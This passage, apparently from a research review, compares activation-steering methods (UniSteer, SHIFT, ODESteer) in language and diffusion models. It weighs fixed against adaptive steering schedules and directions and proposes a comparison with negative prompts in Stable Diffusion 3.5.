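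UniSteer can take several requirements in one description, which avoids adding separate vectors. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the share of answers that met every rule rose only from 10.4% to 13.1% with up to ten rules, and stayed at 21.5% with up to five. The prompt already contained the rules, so these tests measure what UniSteer adds to written instructions, not whether it can replace them.

### Fixed and adaptive signals

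The strongest evidence for adapting steering concerns its timing. Scheduling improved text quality at equal control in most of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, and SHIFT's effect came almost entirely from the first half of generation. But both use averages computed in advance, so adapting the timing does not require measuring each sample.

Adapting the strength to the input helped less in SHIFT. The adaptive version removed about as much unwanted content as a constant strength of 25, with slightly better FID and CLIP scores.

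It is less clear how much the direction needs to adapt. In Flux, a single vector field worked as well as step-specific ones. UniSteer's edits depend on the activation and often beat fixed vectors by a wide margin, but it also uses a large network trained on about 270,000 examples. ODESteer's earlier gains on TruthfulQA are cleaner evidence for adapting the direction, although it did poorly on most of the tasks here.

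None of these experiments compares a stored steering vector with classifier-free guidance on the same model and request, with the degree of control held equal. Konovalova and colleagues compared SHIFT with methods that change the model's weights, not with negative prompts. Wu and Summa kept γ fixed, so their results do not show whether steering could replace some of the guidance. Zhou and colleagues left out classifier-based guidance because it did not directly apply to their models.

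Stable Diffusion 3.5 would suit the comparison because it accepts negative prompts and SHIFT has already cut detections there from 267 to 29 without worsening FID. Researchers could test a negative prompt, a stored vector and both together over a range of strengths, then compare image quality and computing time at equal removal rates. They could also test a version that keeps the vector's direction but sets its strength from the guidance difference at each step. This would separate the benefit of measuring the current sample from the benefit of recomputing the direction.
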